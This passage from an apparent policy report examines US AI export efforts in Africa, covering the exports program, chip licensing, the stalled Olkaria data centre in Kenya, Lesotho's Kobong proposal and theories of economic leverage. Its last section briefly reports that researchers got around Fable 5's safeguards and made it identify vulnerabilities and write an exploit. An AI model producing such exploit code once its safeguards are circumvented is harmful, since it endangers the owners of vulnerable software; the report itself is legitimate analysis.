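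At Konza, the Chinese loan came with the contract. An American consortium offers a ministry a product and an introduction to a lender, which then decides for itself whether to lend. This separate decision may protect American taxpayers from bad loans and keep the buyer from borrowing for something it doesn't need, but it also makes financing slower and less certain for a government with no money of its own to spend.

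#### The first 33 consortia

Companies submitted 78 applications by the 30 June 2026 deadline, according to the International Trade Administration (2026), the Commerce agency that runs the program. Commerce named the first 33 consortia on 16 November, about two months later than its timetable implied. Nineteen companies lead them, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, and several lead more than one. Selection gives the consortia access to government support but no export contracts (IANS, *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push*, 2026).

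Salesforce, an American business software company, leads one of the 33 groups the US picked to export AI. Its package runs on the company's own cloud architecture and includes data-management software, a platform for AI agents, and a mix of its own and other companies' models, according to *Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export ‘Super Intelligence’* (Stan, 2026). This is mainly rented software, so an African ministry that bought it might get useful tools but no new data centre in its country.

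It is unclear whether any of the 33 packages is aimed at Africa. Each consortium had to name a target country or regional bloc, but it did not need a buyer and could also offer its package worldwide. IANS names no African market in its report on the list. A worldwide offer would include Africa, but it would be weak evidence that anyone had designed the package for African prices, languages or power supplies.

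The second phase may suit African buyers better. On 30 November Commerce began accepting applications from "on-demand" consortia, which form for a specific deal and supply only the layers it requires. A government that already has a data centre and needs chips, as Kenya does at Konza, could ask for the chips alone. The think tank IFP had pressed Commerce for this flexibility, arguing that data-centre-scale packages would exclude many developing countries. Chinese companies already sell to such customers. CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025) describes how Huawei and Alibaba market "AI in a box", a bundle of chips, cloud services and trained models for buyers with less technical expertise.

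### Chips and export licences

The United States controls sales of advanced AI chips through export licences issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Rules from October 2023 require a licence for sales to Egypt, Libya and Sudan, and for sales anywhere to companies with headquarters in China. Under those rules, an ordinary private buyer in Kenya, Nigeria or South Africa needs no licence for the same chips.

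The AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, days before leaving office, would have changed this by extending licensing to most of the world. It sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy freely, while China, Russia and other states under American arms embargoes could buy almost nothing. Most African countries were in the middle tier, with a limit of roughly 50,000 advanced GPUs per country through 2027. American cloud companies could apply for separate approval to put up to 7% of their AI computing in any one middle-tier country.

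The limit would hardly have affected African buyers, since it was more than three times the estimated total for the whole continent. The approval requirement would have mattered more. Orders of up to about 1,700 GPUs a year were exempt, but Cassava's plan for Nvidia GPUs comes to at least 3,000 a year, so a company of that size would have needed approval from Washington for an order that is small by American standards.

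On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The 2023 rules stayed in place. *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment article, had described the rule as an attempt to balance control over technology, sales of American products and leverage for deals between governments. It recommended keeping the tiers in a modified form and using chips to strike deals with "geopolitical swing states".

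Withdrawing the rule made American chips easier to buy but reduced Washington's leverage. If a sale to Nairobi needs no licence, American officials have no routine chance to attach conditions to it. They have that chance with Egypt, where the AI data centre planned for the new capital would need licensed chips. The program's promise of faster licensing is therefore more useful to companies selling in Egypt than to those selling in Kenya.

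Governments that need licences can also negotiate with Washington directly. Qatar, which like Egypt is on the 2023 licensing list, reached an agreement in November 2026 that will allow it to buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced American chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). An African government could ask for similar treatment but would have much less money to offer.

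American controls also extend to Chinese chips. On the day it announced the end of the diffusion rule, Commerce warned that anyone using Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D chips risked breaking American export law. Commerce reasoned that Huawei had probably designed or made the chips with American technology and without the necessary licence, and American law forbids dealing in goods exported or made in violation of the controls. The first announcement applied the warning to use "anywhere in the world". Commerce removed that phrase within days but kept the warning.

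The practical risk for an African operator is losing access to American suppliers, which would be serious for one that also buys from Nvidia or Microsoft. The warning probably affects few existing African projects, because Chinese companies have supplied little AI equipment there. It matters more when a government upgrades a Huawei-built data centre and Huawei offers its own chips.

An African buyer planning for five years also has to consider how often American policy changes. Even if it needs no licence today, it may need one before its second order arrives. Lawfare argues that policy swings between strict and lax because strict controls cost American chip companies billions of dollars in lost sales to China, and the United States relies on those companies for its technological lead.

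### Would the deals happen anyway?

The main criticism of the exports program is that it may support deals that companies would have made without it. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, accept the strategic case for the program but worry that the government will approve such deals and take the credit. They want the administration to use the program as economic statecraft, directing support to deals where it would change the outcome.

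The record in Africa supports their concern. Microsoft, Amazon and Google had all opened cloud regions in South Africa before the program existed. Commerce also requires the lead company in each consortium to have experience selling abroad, which favours companies that need the least help. Salesforce, for example, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries.

Defenders of the program answer that early sales matter because customers find it hard to switch later. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *America has a plan to win the AI export race*, concedes that American export promotion has a "checkered record" and has too often served well-connected interests, but argues that relationships with Chinese suppliers deepen over time and that the assumptions about governance built into a system outlast the first contract. The America First Policy Institute's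 *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* adds that American standards will spread along with American technology. Both arguments explain why additional sales would be valuable to Washington, but neither shows that the program produces them.

Commerce's criteria partly address the objection. A proposal has a stronger case when American involvement could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern. But the criteria also favour markets with "demonstrated demand", and in Africa these two aims often conflict. Demand is easiest to demonstrate in South Africa, where American companies are already established. American help would make more difference in a country with no cloud region, but a company would struggle to prove demand there.

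Amaka Yvonne Onyemenam, writing for the Atlantic Council, doubts that finance and advocacy address the main obstacles in many African states, which she sees as electricity, procurement and regulation. She thinks investing first in the institutions responsible for them might do more to win the market. If she is right, the program could choose the right countries by Winter-Levy and Tawil's test and still fail to get much built.

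### The case for an agreement with Kenya

In *A Kenya Technology Prosperity Deal Could Help Washington Secure Durable AI Partnerships* (2026), Jane Munga of the Carnegie Endowment argues that the United States should sign a Technology Prosperity Deal with Kenya. These deals are agreements between two governments to cooperate on technology. The United States has signed them with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Sweden, but not with any African country. Munga finds that it has no structured AI partnership of any kind in Africa.

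She starts by contrasting American AI strategy, which is about competition between great powers, with African strategies, which treat AI mainly as a tool for development. Both assume that success depends on partners, yet the two sides are building their partnerships "around each other rather than with each other". An agreement tailored to one country could reconcile their priorities, which a standard package from a menu cannot do. She chooses Kenya partly because its strategic interests align with America's, and she warns that delay could let competing technology become entrenched in countries such as Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa as well.

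Britain's experience is the strongest evidence against relying on such an agreement. Washington signed its deal with London in September 2025 and paused it that December during a wider trade dispute. Kenya has far less economic weight than Britain, so it would have less protection if an unrelated quarrel arose. This supports Sany's recommendation of backing in American law, since a president can drop a memorandum more easily than Congress can repeal a statute.

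A technology agreement would also not solve Kenya's problem on its own. The Microsoft–G42 project already had an American company and Emirati capital, but it stalled over guarantees and energy. An agreement would help if it included money for power or shared the risk of unused capacity. If it contained only promises to cooperate, Kenya would still have to decide whether to pay for computing that its customers might not use.

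Munga's proposal has an advantage over the exports program because Kenya would help write the terms. Its negotiators could ask for local copies of data, training for Kenyan engineers or the right to run models on Kenyan machines. A company in the exports program may offer some of these if a buyer insists, but the program's rules don't require them.

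## Why announced projects are or are not built

A data centre can give its supplier influence only if it is built. Two American-backed projects in Africa are not under construction. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion data centre at Olkaria in Kenya in 2024, and the American company Convalt Energy agreed a $6.2 billion power and data-centre project with Lesotho in 2026.

### How the Olkaria project began

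Olkaria is a geothermal field about 100 kilometres north-west of Nairobi, where steam drives turbines day and night. The plan for a data centre there began with the UAE, and American involvement came later. In March 2024 the UAE's investment ministry signed a memorandum with Kenya's ICT ministry for data centres of up to 1,000 MW, according to Middle East AI News' *Microsoft and G42 announce $1 billion digital investment in Kenya*. G42, an Emirati AI company, also agreed to build at Olkaria with EcoCloud, a Kenyan developer, starting with 100 MW, World Energy reported. In April, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, which had agreed to sell its Chinese holdings and remove Huawei equipment from its systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's massive Kenya AI data center*.

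Microsoft and G42 announced the $1 billion package in May 2024, during President William Ruto's state visit to Washington. G42 would build the campus, and Microsoft would use it to open an East African region of Azure, its cloud service. The package also included AI models for local languages, an innovation lab and better network connections. The companies and Kenya's ICT ministry set out these plans in a letter of intent that the American and Emirati governments helped draft, according to HapaKenya's *Microsoft to invest 1 billion in the Kenyan digital economy* (2024).

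A letter of intent normally doesn't oblige anyone to build. The companies planned to open the data centre within 24 months of signing "definitive agreements", so that period would begin only when they signed a later contract. Public statements made the project sound more certain. Microsoft's *Accelerating AI opportunity and climate solutions in Africa* (2024), published a week after the announcement, listed the campus among the ways the company was "turning these possibilities into reality". Ruto later told an audience, "We signed the contract".

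### The search for a business case

Kenyan officials expected eCitizen, the government's online services platform, to be one of the first customers of the Microsoft-G42 data centre in Kenya, alongside private companies across East Africa, according to TechTrendsKE's *Kenya Slows Microsoft-G42 Data Centre Push Over Power Constraints* (2026). In 2025, the technology ministry submitted a concept note to the National Treasury to unlock funding, but the Treasury did not approve it. By August 2025, when Kenyan officials met Microsoft executives, it was clear that the centre would miss its target of May 2026, according to Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026).

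Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026) reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, that Microsoft and G42 asked Kenya's government to promise to pay for a certain amount of computing capacity every year. The talks broke down when Kenya could not offer as much as Microsoft wanted.

Suppose a company needs $150 million a year to cover the costs of a data centre and expects $50 million from private customers. It asks the government to promise $100 million a year for ten years to reserve the rest of the machines. If ministries use everything they have reserved, the promise costs the government nothing extra. If they use only 30%, the government pays $100 million a year for computing that would have cost $30 million at the same hourly price, and the other $70 million a year, or $700 million over the ten years, pays for idle machines. Without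 the promise, the company would have to absorb that loss, so it might not build the data centre.

The amount Microsoft and G42 actually asked for is not public. Sandy Okoth of Invest Kenya, the state investment agency, said G42 wanted state-backed guarantees for the full expansion of the site. Okoth said this would have made taxpayers "de facto liability bearers in a private sector investment" (allAfrica, *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres*, 2026).

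The companies had good reason to worry about demand. allAfrica cites an industry estimate that all the data centres running in East Africa in 2025 drew a total of 30 MW. The first phase at Olkaria would have been 100 MW, more than three times as much. The Next Web's *Microsoft-G42 Kenya data centre stalls over government offtake demands* says that large cloud companies don't usually ask host governments for such guarantees, and that Microsoft did so because local businesses could not fill a $1 billion facility.

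In May 2026, renting an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, cost about $13.55 an hour in Africa, 85% more than the world average of $7.32, according to Sarah Rees of the price-tracking company Signwl. Rees attributes the difference to scarce supply and expensive energy. A new supplier might therefore find customers by charging less, but nobody knows how many.

Microsoft also wanted Kenya to bring in neighbouring countries as customers and to guarantee network connections across the region, according to Mwanaspoti's *Kenya, Microsoft differ on Sh129bn data centre*. John Tanui, the senior civil servant at the ICT ministry, replied that customers pay for cloud services according to use, and that Kenya could not decide for other countries.

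### The power arithmetic

Ruto has given a different explanation, that Kenya does not have enough electricity. On 29 April 2026 he told local leaders at State House that the data centre needed 1,000 MW, that Kenya had 3,000 MW, and that turning the centre on would have meant "switching off half of Kenya", according to *Why Kenya must raise power output to 10,000MW* (Wanjala, 2026). He had made much the same point to Kenyans in Qatar in November 2025, citing 2,300 MW instead of 3,000 MW. He also said then that Kenya was cutting power to some areas between 5 pm and 10 pm to keep the grid stable, according to *Kenya's $1B Microsoft data centre project in limbo over power concerns* (Kimani, 2026).

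Installed capacity is the most that all of a country's power stations could produce, about 3,000 MW in Kenya, while peak demand is the most that customers use at one moment. Tom's Hardware cites a record peak of 2,444 MW in January 2026, from the state generating company KenGen. Kimani puts the 2025 peak above 3,000 MW, but KenGen's figure is more credible because it comes from the main generator and is close to Ruto's 2,300 MW and Okoth's 2,400 MW.

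| Proposed data centre | Share of installed capacity (3,000 MW) | Share of record peak demand (2,444 MW) |
|---|---|---|
| EcoCloud's smaller project, 60 MW | 2% | 2.5% |
| Olkaria, first phase, 100 MW | 3% | 4% |
| Olkaria, full site, 1,000 MW | 33% | 41% |

The full 1,000 MW site would have needed a third of Kenya's capacity, or about two-fifths of its peak demand, so "half" is a modest exaggeration. The 100 MW first phase would still have been a serious load, because a data centre runs all night and all the Olkaria plants together produce only roughly 950 MW. Kenya's grid already cuts off customers in the evening, so even the first phase would require new power stations or more cuts. But new wells and turbines for 100 MW are a normal investment for a country with Kenya's geothermal industry, while 1,000 MW would mean doubling Olkaria.

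The $1 billion would not have paid for the full 1,000 MW site. Mwanaspoti cites construction costs of about $10 million per megawatt, and more than $20 million for data centres designed for AI. At those prices, $1 billion buys between 50 and 100 MW. Ruto was comparing Kenya's grid with an expansion that nobody had yet offered to finance.

The 1,000 MW figure, too, predated the Washington visit, as the ICT ministry had signed a memorandum with the UAE for up to that amount two months earlier. President Ruto also had a reason to stress electricity. Semafor reports that he faces an election in 2027 and was using the data centre to argue for a $38 billion programme of energy and other infrastructure, funded partly by selling state assets.

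The payment dispute therefore explains the delay better than the power shortage does. A shortage could have limited the site to its first phase, but the companies could not agree on terms for that phase either. The two problems are connected, though. If Okoth is right that G42 wanted guarantees for the whole expansion, a larger site meant both more power stations and a larger bill for taxpayers.

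### Is the project still alive?

Kenyan officials have contradicted each other. On 9 May 2026, ten days after Ruto's speech, the government's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said that the project was still on and that reports of its suspension had misread the president (Lusige 2026, *Kenya's Ksh.129B Microsoft Data Centre project still on, Ambassador Thigo clarifies*). Tanui told the Business Daily, a Kenyan newspaper, that talks "have not collapsed" and that the project was in its "gestation stage", according to the article on Mwanaspoti's site. Tanui also told Bloomberg that the data centre's size "still requires some structuring" (Tolomia 2026, *A $1 billion Microsoft data center is stalling*). In June, however, allAfrica reported that the project "did not proceed".

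There was no sign of a breakthrough at Olkaria in the autumn. In September Microsoft appointed Angela Nganga, whose background is in government relations, to lead its East African business. *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (Whitehead, 2026) still called Olkaria the company's most stalled African project. On 12 October Microsoft told staff at its Africa Development Centre in Nairobi that it was closing the engineering operations there, according to *Microsoft’s Nairobi Africa Development Centre Reportedly Closing Its Engineering Operations* (Whitehead, 2026). Those engineers were not building the data centre, so the closure is only weak evidence about Olkaria, but it doesn't suggest that Microsoft is about to expand in Kenya.

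Negotiations over Olkaria are unfinished, and the project has no construction and no new opening date. The original plan will probably never be built, but a smaller version might be, since EcoCloud's 60 MW project was still under discussion in May. The Next Web suggests that G42 could pay for most of a smaller centre and Microsoft could rent space in it. That would shift the risk of unused capacity from Kenya's taxpayers to Emirati investors.

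Other companies are going ahead in Kenya without such guarantees. Oracle, an American software and cloud company, chose the Nairobi data centre company iXAfrica in January 2026 to host its cloud region. Oracle was moving closer to launch in November, according to Telecompaper's *Oracle discusses Nairobi Region progress with Kenyan government*. Tanui said that Oracle and the other data centres in the country needed only power, connectivity and security from the government. Nxtra, a subsidiary of the telecoms company Airtel Africa, began building a 44 MW data centre outside Nairobi in September 2025.

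The Greek company Amaco Energy Group has proposed a third approach, a $1.5 billion AI data centre in Mombasa that would run without any power from the national grid (Whitehead, 2026, *Greek Firm Proposes $1.5bn Off-Grid AI Data Centre in Mombasa*). Building its own power supply would solve the problem that Ruto described, but Amaco would still need customers, the problem that ended the talks with Microsoft.

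### The Lesotho agreement

In June 2026 Lesotho's government and Convalt Energy announced a "binding" memorandum of agreement to build a hydropower plant of at least 1,200 MW and an AI data centre at Kobong, in the Mokhotlong district. The plan still depends on feasibility studies, financing, permits, regulatory approval and definitive agreements, according to International Water Power's *Convalt and Lesotho unveil $6.2bn hydropower and AI infrastructure partnership* (2026). The memorandum therefore probably commits the parties to developing the plan, but not to building the plant or the data centre.

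American officials presented Lesotho's Kobong project as a major success. Frank Garcia, the State Department's senior official for Africa, told Fox News that the project included a 900 MW data centre, would raise Lesotho's generating capacity by about 1,600% and would bring about $2 billion in American equipment exports, ChinaTechNews reported. The American chargé d'affaires, Thomas Hines, called it trade over aid, according to Telecompaper's *Convalt backs Lesotho's USD 6 bln Kobong Project*. If the State Department's count of $25.67 billion in African deals includes Kobong, the agreement accounts for about a quarter of the total.

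#### What would power it

If 1,200 MW is 1,600% of Lesotho's present generating capacity, the country has about 75 MW today. Mokhethi's *Gone with the wind* gives 73 MW. The data centre alone would need 12 times as much power as all of Lesotho's existing plants can produce.

The new plant could not supply that power by itself. Garcia describes it as pumped storage, which pumps water to an upper reservoir when electricity is plentiful and releases it through turbines when electricity is scarce. Such a plant adds capacity at the busiest hours, but it typically returns about 80% of the electricity used for pumping. A river flowing into the upper reservoir could add some energy, but the electricity for pumping would still have to come from elsewhere.

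The most likely source is the solar farm of about 4,600 MW that Convalt and Lesotho say they *could* also develop, together with batteries that hold up to 4 gigawatt-hours (GWh). A rough calculation shows how much of it the data centre would need:

1. Suppose the panels power the data centre directly for ten hours a day. At 900 MW, that takes 9 GWh.
2. For the other 14 hours the data centre needs 12.6 GWh from storage. Full batteries can supply 4 GWh, which leaves 8.6 GWh for the hydropower plant.
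3. At 80% efficiency, the plant needs about 10.8 GWh of pumping power to return 8.6 GWh. The batteries need about 4.4 GWh of charging, allowing for their own losses.
4. The total is about 24 GWh a day.

Panels in a sunny country average between a fifth and a quarter of their rated output over a full day and night, so 4,600 MW of panels would produce 22 to 28 GWh a day. The data centre would use nearly all of this, and in a poor month it would need more than the panels produced. The solar farm is therefore essential to the project, and Lesotho could not run the data centre at full power and also export much electricity. The alternative is to buy cheap power at night from Eskom, the South African utility that already supplies much of Lesotho's electricity, but this would increase the dependence on imports that the government wants to reduce.

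#### Who would pay and who would buy

The announced budget of $6.2 billion also seems too low, since it has to cover the hydropower plant as well as the data centre. At $10 million per megawatt, the lower of the costs that Mwanaspoti cites, a 900 MW data centre alone would cost about $9 billion. The budget makes sense only if the data centre starts much smaller or its tenants pay for most of it.

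The agreement is worth nearly three times Lesotho's annual economic output, so the government could not finance it. Convalt's chief executive, Hari Achuthan, says that private investors will pay for the project, Convalt will take the risk and the state will give no guarantees, according to GroundUp's *South Africa* (2026). Convalt plans to disclose the financing after a feasibility study that will take about a year. It expects to seek money from shareholders, development banks and lenders who lend against a project's future income.

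Those lenders will ask who has promised to buy the computing, and reports of the agreement name no customer. In the talks over Olkaria, Microsoft wanted a guaranteed income before it would build 100 MW, even though it is one of the richest companies in the world and Kenya's economy is much larger than Lesotho's. Convalt will find it harder to borrow than Microsoft would, so Lesotho may be asked for the guarantees that Achuthan says will not be needed.

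Convalt has little record of finishing projects on this scale. *Lesotho's Mountain Gamble* (2026) reports that the company's largest completed project is an 8 MW plant in India, and that construction will not begin before 2029. GroundUp adds that Convalt received a public loan of $1.05 million but never built a planned solar-panel factory in New York, and that the matter ended in a settlement. Two bitcoin-mining companies accused Convalt of fraud in a 2022 lawsuit, but no court tested the allegations.

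The choice of a local partner in Lesotho could also involve a conflict of interest. The energy minister named Sekhametsi, an investment company, as a possible partner. The public works minister, Matjato Moteane, co-founded Sekhametsi and holds shares worth about 27 million maloti ($1.7 million). Moteane says he has declared the interest and will stay out of cabinet discussions, and Sekhametsi says nobody has approached it yet.

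Mokhethi describes an earlier $15 billion wind farm in Lesotho that its backers called Africa's largest renewable energy project and that later disappeared from the country's plans. Kobong could still be built, since a good feasibility study could attract a stronger partner. But for now it is a proposal without a lender, a customer or a confirmed source of power, and it should not count as infrastructure that the United States has built in Africa.

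### Why Konza got built

Huawei built Kenya's state data centre at Konza with a Chinese state loan, which Kenya agreed to repay whether or not customers came. Nobody has made a similar commitment to pay for Olkaria or Kobong. Kenya now owes about $16 million a year on the Konza loan, which is economically close to a capacity payment. It accepted at Konza the kind of risk that it refused at Olkaria, though at Konza it got a building of its own in return.

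| Project | Who has agreed to pay if the machines stand idle | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Konza data centre | Kenyan taxpayers, through the loan | Operating |
| Oracle cloud region, Nairobi | Oracle and its host, with no state guarantee | Close to launch |
| Nxtra data centre, 44 MW | Airtel Africa | Construction began in 2025 |
| Olkaria, 100 to 1,000 MW | Nobody | Stalled |
| Kobong, 900 MW | Convalt says that it will, but it has no financing yet | Feasibility study |

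In this small group, the projects that moved forward were small enough for a single party to carry the risk, and that party had committed itself. Whether the supplier was Chinese or American does not distinguish them from the other projects. Oracle is American, and so are Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which run cloud regions in South Africa.

The Konza centre is finished but does not earn enough to cover its running costs. TechTrendsKE reports that demand for cloud computing in Kenya has outgrown Konza's original design, but gives no figure for how much of the centre is in use. Banks and technology companies want more computing, but private operators in Nairobi move faster, charge less and are closer to these customers than Konza, which is 80 kilometres away. Most of the demand Konza can count on comes from government departments.

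This also helps explain the Treasury's caution over Olkaria. A promise to Microsoft would have committed Kenya to a second supply of government computing while it was still paying for the first.

### Finance, power and state capacity

In her Atlantic Council article, Onyemenam argues that in the contest between Chinese and American AI in Africa, the quality of the models will matter less than power, finance and states' ability to regulate, buy and use what foreign companies offer. She points out that Huawei overtook Nokia and Ericsson in African telecoms through vendor finance, complete packages and fast delivery, not through much better technology. Cassava could make its deal with Nvidia because it already owned a fibre network from Cape Town to Cairo, data centres and a renewable energy business. South Africa's local ownership rules kept the satellite internet company Starlink out for years.

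There is strong evidence that finance and power affect whether projects are built. The Olkaria project had backing from one of the world's largest software companies, capital from the Gulf and support from two governments, and better models would not have helped it. But the case is not evidence that model quality matters less than infrastructure, because Kenya was deciding whether to promise money, not choosing between American and Chinese models.

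State capacity is the weaker part of the argument. Onyemenam attributes the failure at Olkaria to Kenya's "absorptive ability, or willingness", but a government may be unwilling to sign a contract because it has the capacity to assess it. Kenya's Treasury refused a commitment that could have cost taxpayers a great deal, and officials offered cheaper help instead, such as lower electricity prices for heavy users at off-peak hours and the right to buy power privately over state lines. Lesotho, with far fewer resources, signed with a company whose largest finished project is less than 1% of the size of the plant it has promised. If stronger institutions lead governments to reject bad deals, investing in them may reduce the number of American projects in Africa, at least at first, while improving those that remain.

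The argument also applies less to services that need no local construction. An African company can use an American model over the internet or download a Chinese one, and that choice depends more on quality and price than on a ministry's ability to negotiate a 20-year contract.

Onyemenam thinks that American and Chinese models are both good enough for most current uses in African governments and businesses, so buyers can treat them as nearly interchangeable. She adds that this would change if AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, made the best models far more productive than the rest. A ministry might then accept higher prices, worse terms or lock-in to get the best model. Electricity and finance would still determine where companies build data centres, but a country without one could rent the best model from abroad, and the supplier would gain influence there without building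 anything.

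## When dependence on a supplier becomes leverage

Some foreign suppliers are easy to replace, and even one that is hard to replace does not always expose an African government to political pressure. A shop owner in Lagos who uses an American chatbot to write advertising copy can switch to a Chinese one within a minute. Kenya could not replace its data centre at Konza so easily, because Huawei supplied the equipment, the network upgrades and the cameras under one contract. Even so, Kenya comes under pressure only if China's government wants something from it and can threaten a loss that Kenya would make concessions to avoid.

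Toluwani Akinniyi, a cybersecurity consultant, told the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay in June 2026 that many governments think they have acquired AI capability when they have only "temporary permission to use infrastructure controlled by another country". That is accurate for rented services, but how much leverage it gives the other country depends on what the customer could do if the permission ended.

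### The cost of leaving, layer by layer

Onyemenam argues in her Atlantic Council article that dependence is "sticky" because the costs of switching come more from infrastructure than from software. She does not estimate those costs or how long switching takes. The times below are rough estimates, based partly on African projects such as Konza and Cassava's GPU order.

| Layer | What changing supplier involves | Rough time | What a foreign government could stop at once |
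|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Building another plant or importing electricity | One to two years for a solar farm, up to a decade for a large dam | Little, once the plant is running |
| Data-centre building | Hiring another operator, or building again | Months for an operator, one to three years for a building | Remote management, if the operator is foreign |
| Chips and servers | Buying new machines and adapting software to them | Months, usually when the old machines wear out | New sales, parts and updates, but not installed machines |
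| Cloud services | Copying the data out and rebuilding programs | Months to several years | The whole service |
| Models on the developer's servers | Connecting the application to another model and testing it | Days to months | The whole service |
| Downloaded models | Downloading another model and testing it | Days to weeks | Nothing that the user already has |
| Applications | Moving records and retraining staff | Months to years | The service, if it runs abroad |

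Power stations and buildings take the longest to replace, but a foreign government has few ways to switch them off. It can cut off access to a hosted model in an afternoon, but most customers can quickly move to another. Cloud services take a long time to replace and can be cut off quickly, so a host country is more exposed through a rented cloud than through a foreign-built power station, even if the power station cost a hundred times as much.

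Copying the data alone can take months. A ministry that keeps one petabyte (a million gigabytes) with a cloud company would need about 93 days to copy it over a connection of one gigabit per second running at full speed. Engineers would also have to rewrite any programs that rely on the company's own databases and login systems. A ministry that already keeps a current copy elsewhere avoids the wait but still has to rewrite those programs.

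African customers can lose access to an American service even when it runs from a local data centre. In *When the plug gets pulled* (2026), an Atlantic Council article, Yasmine Abdillahi points out that American export controls generally apply to the technology and the company, wherever the server is. Washington could therefore order an American company to suspend a service it runs from Johannesburg.

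### The theory of economic pressure

The economist Albert Hirschman set out the basic theory in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which examined how Nazi Germany used trade to gain power over smaller countries in eastern Europe. He distinguished two effects of trade. The supply effect gives a country goods that make it stronger, such as oil or metals for its army. The influence effect makes other countries depend on trade that it can interrupt. Eichengreen, in *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945*, describes how a dominant state could arrange its trade so that a disruption would hurt its partner more than itself.

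Suppose a large country buys half of a small country's exports, and these make up 1% of the large country's imports. If the trade stops, the small country faces a crisis, while the large one has to find a few new suppliers. Hirschman thought the resulting influence depended on how much the small country gained from the trade, how long and painful its adjustment to losing the trade would be, and how many of its citizens had an interest in keeping the trade going. In a cloud deal, those citizens would include local resellers and engineers whose qualifications are in one company's products.

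More than 30 years later, in *Beyond asymmetry* (1978), Hirschman criticised this earlier work for not looking beyond the imbalance. A dependent country has a strong reason to think about the relationship every day, while the dominant country has many other concerns. The dependent country may therefore work harder to escape than the dominant country works to hold it. This fits AI infrastructure in Africa quite well, since the terms of Kenya's government cloud matter a great deal to Kenya's ICT ministry and very little to most officials in Washington or Beijing.

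*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) extended the theory from trade between two countries to networks. Global networks tend to grow unevenly, so most traffic passes through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or shut others out (the chokepoint effect). One example is SWIFT, the Belgium-based messaging system that banks use for international payments. The United States obtained data from SWIFT to trace terrorist financing, and European and American pressure led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks in 2012.

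Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as exploiting a position in an embedded network "to gain a bargaining advantage over others". Under this theory, a country can be exposed even if it buys almost nothing directly from the state that holds that position. An Angolan start-up might pay a Portuguese software company whose product runs on an American cloud, and an order from Washington could affect the start-up through both companies.

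Computing has become a network with central hubs from which a country can cut others off. The United States and China operate more than 90% of the world's usable AI computing power, according to *Borrow the Ceiling While Building Africa's Artificial Intelligence Floor* (Vota, 2026). China has no such hub for Africa's mobile networks. Huawei has built most of the continent's 4G, but each country's network runs on its own equipment, so China would have to act against one operator at a time, through updates, spare parts or remote access.

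### When a threat works

Both theories suggest that a supplier has leverage only when the host has few alternatives, the supplier's threat is credible, and the supplier can bear a break more easily than the host can. An example with invented numbers shows why a high switching cost is not enough.

1. A ministry pays an American cloud company $2 million a year. A rival would charge $1.6 million, but moving would cost $1.5 million once. Over three years, staying costs $6 million and moving costs $6.3 million, so the ministry stays with the more expensive company. This is lock-in.
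2. If the company ended the contract with a year's notice, the ministry could move in time and would lose only $0.3 million. The company has already turned most of its advantage into a higher price, so its government has little left to threaten.
3. If the company cut off the service without notice, the ministry might need three months to recover. If each month cost it $1 million in uncollected taxes and late payments, its total loss would be $3.3 million.
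4. Suppose Washington threatens such a cut unless the ministry removes some Chinese equipment, which would cost $1 million. The ministry should give in only if it thinks the chance of a cut-off is above about 30%, because 30% of $3.3 million is roughly $1 million.

Almost all of the loss comes from the interruption, so a working backup would remove most of the leverage at a modest cost. The leverage also depends on the ministry believing that giving in will protect it. If it expects Washington to cut the service anyway, it has no reason to give in.

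Losing a $2 million contract would hardly matter to a company like Amazon or Microsoft. But if the company's government made it cut off an African customer as punishment, customers in other countries would usually notice, and some would move their data before the same thing happened to them. That wider loss of business gives the government a reason not to punish even a small customer.

Abdillahi warns that buying from China as well as the United States offers "a choice between two foreign dependencies, not independence from either". This is right about legal exposure, since both governments could still give orders to their companies, but less so about leverage. Washington has much less leverage over a ministry that can move from an American supplier to a Chinese one in a week, and the same applies to Beijing in reverse. However, the second supplier has to be kept ready for use, which costs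 money.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could cut off an AI service. On 9 June the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. On the afternoon of 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order included the company's own foreign staff and did not explain the security concern in detail.

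Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, Americans included. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Anthropic then gave the exploit task to eight other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could do it.

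#### Who lost access in Africa

Every African user of Fable 5 lost access to it, but the recorded harm is small. *America Switched Off My AI* (khanmjk, 2026) describes the effect on its author, a software developer in Cape Town who had spent four days using Fable 5 to trace errors in a company's purchasing data and had started to trust it to review other models' work. The developer went back to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, which came close to finishing a difficult programming test after about 70 minutes.

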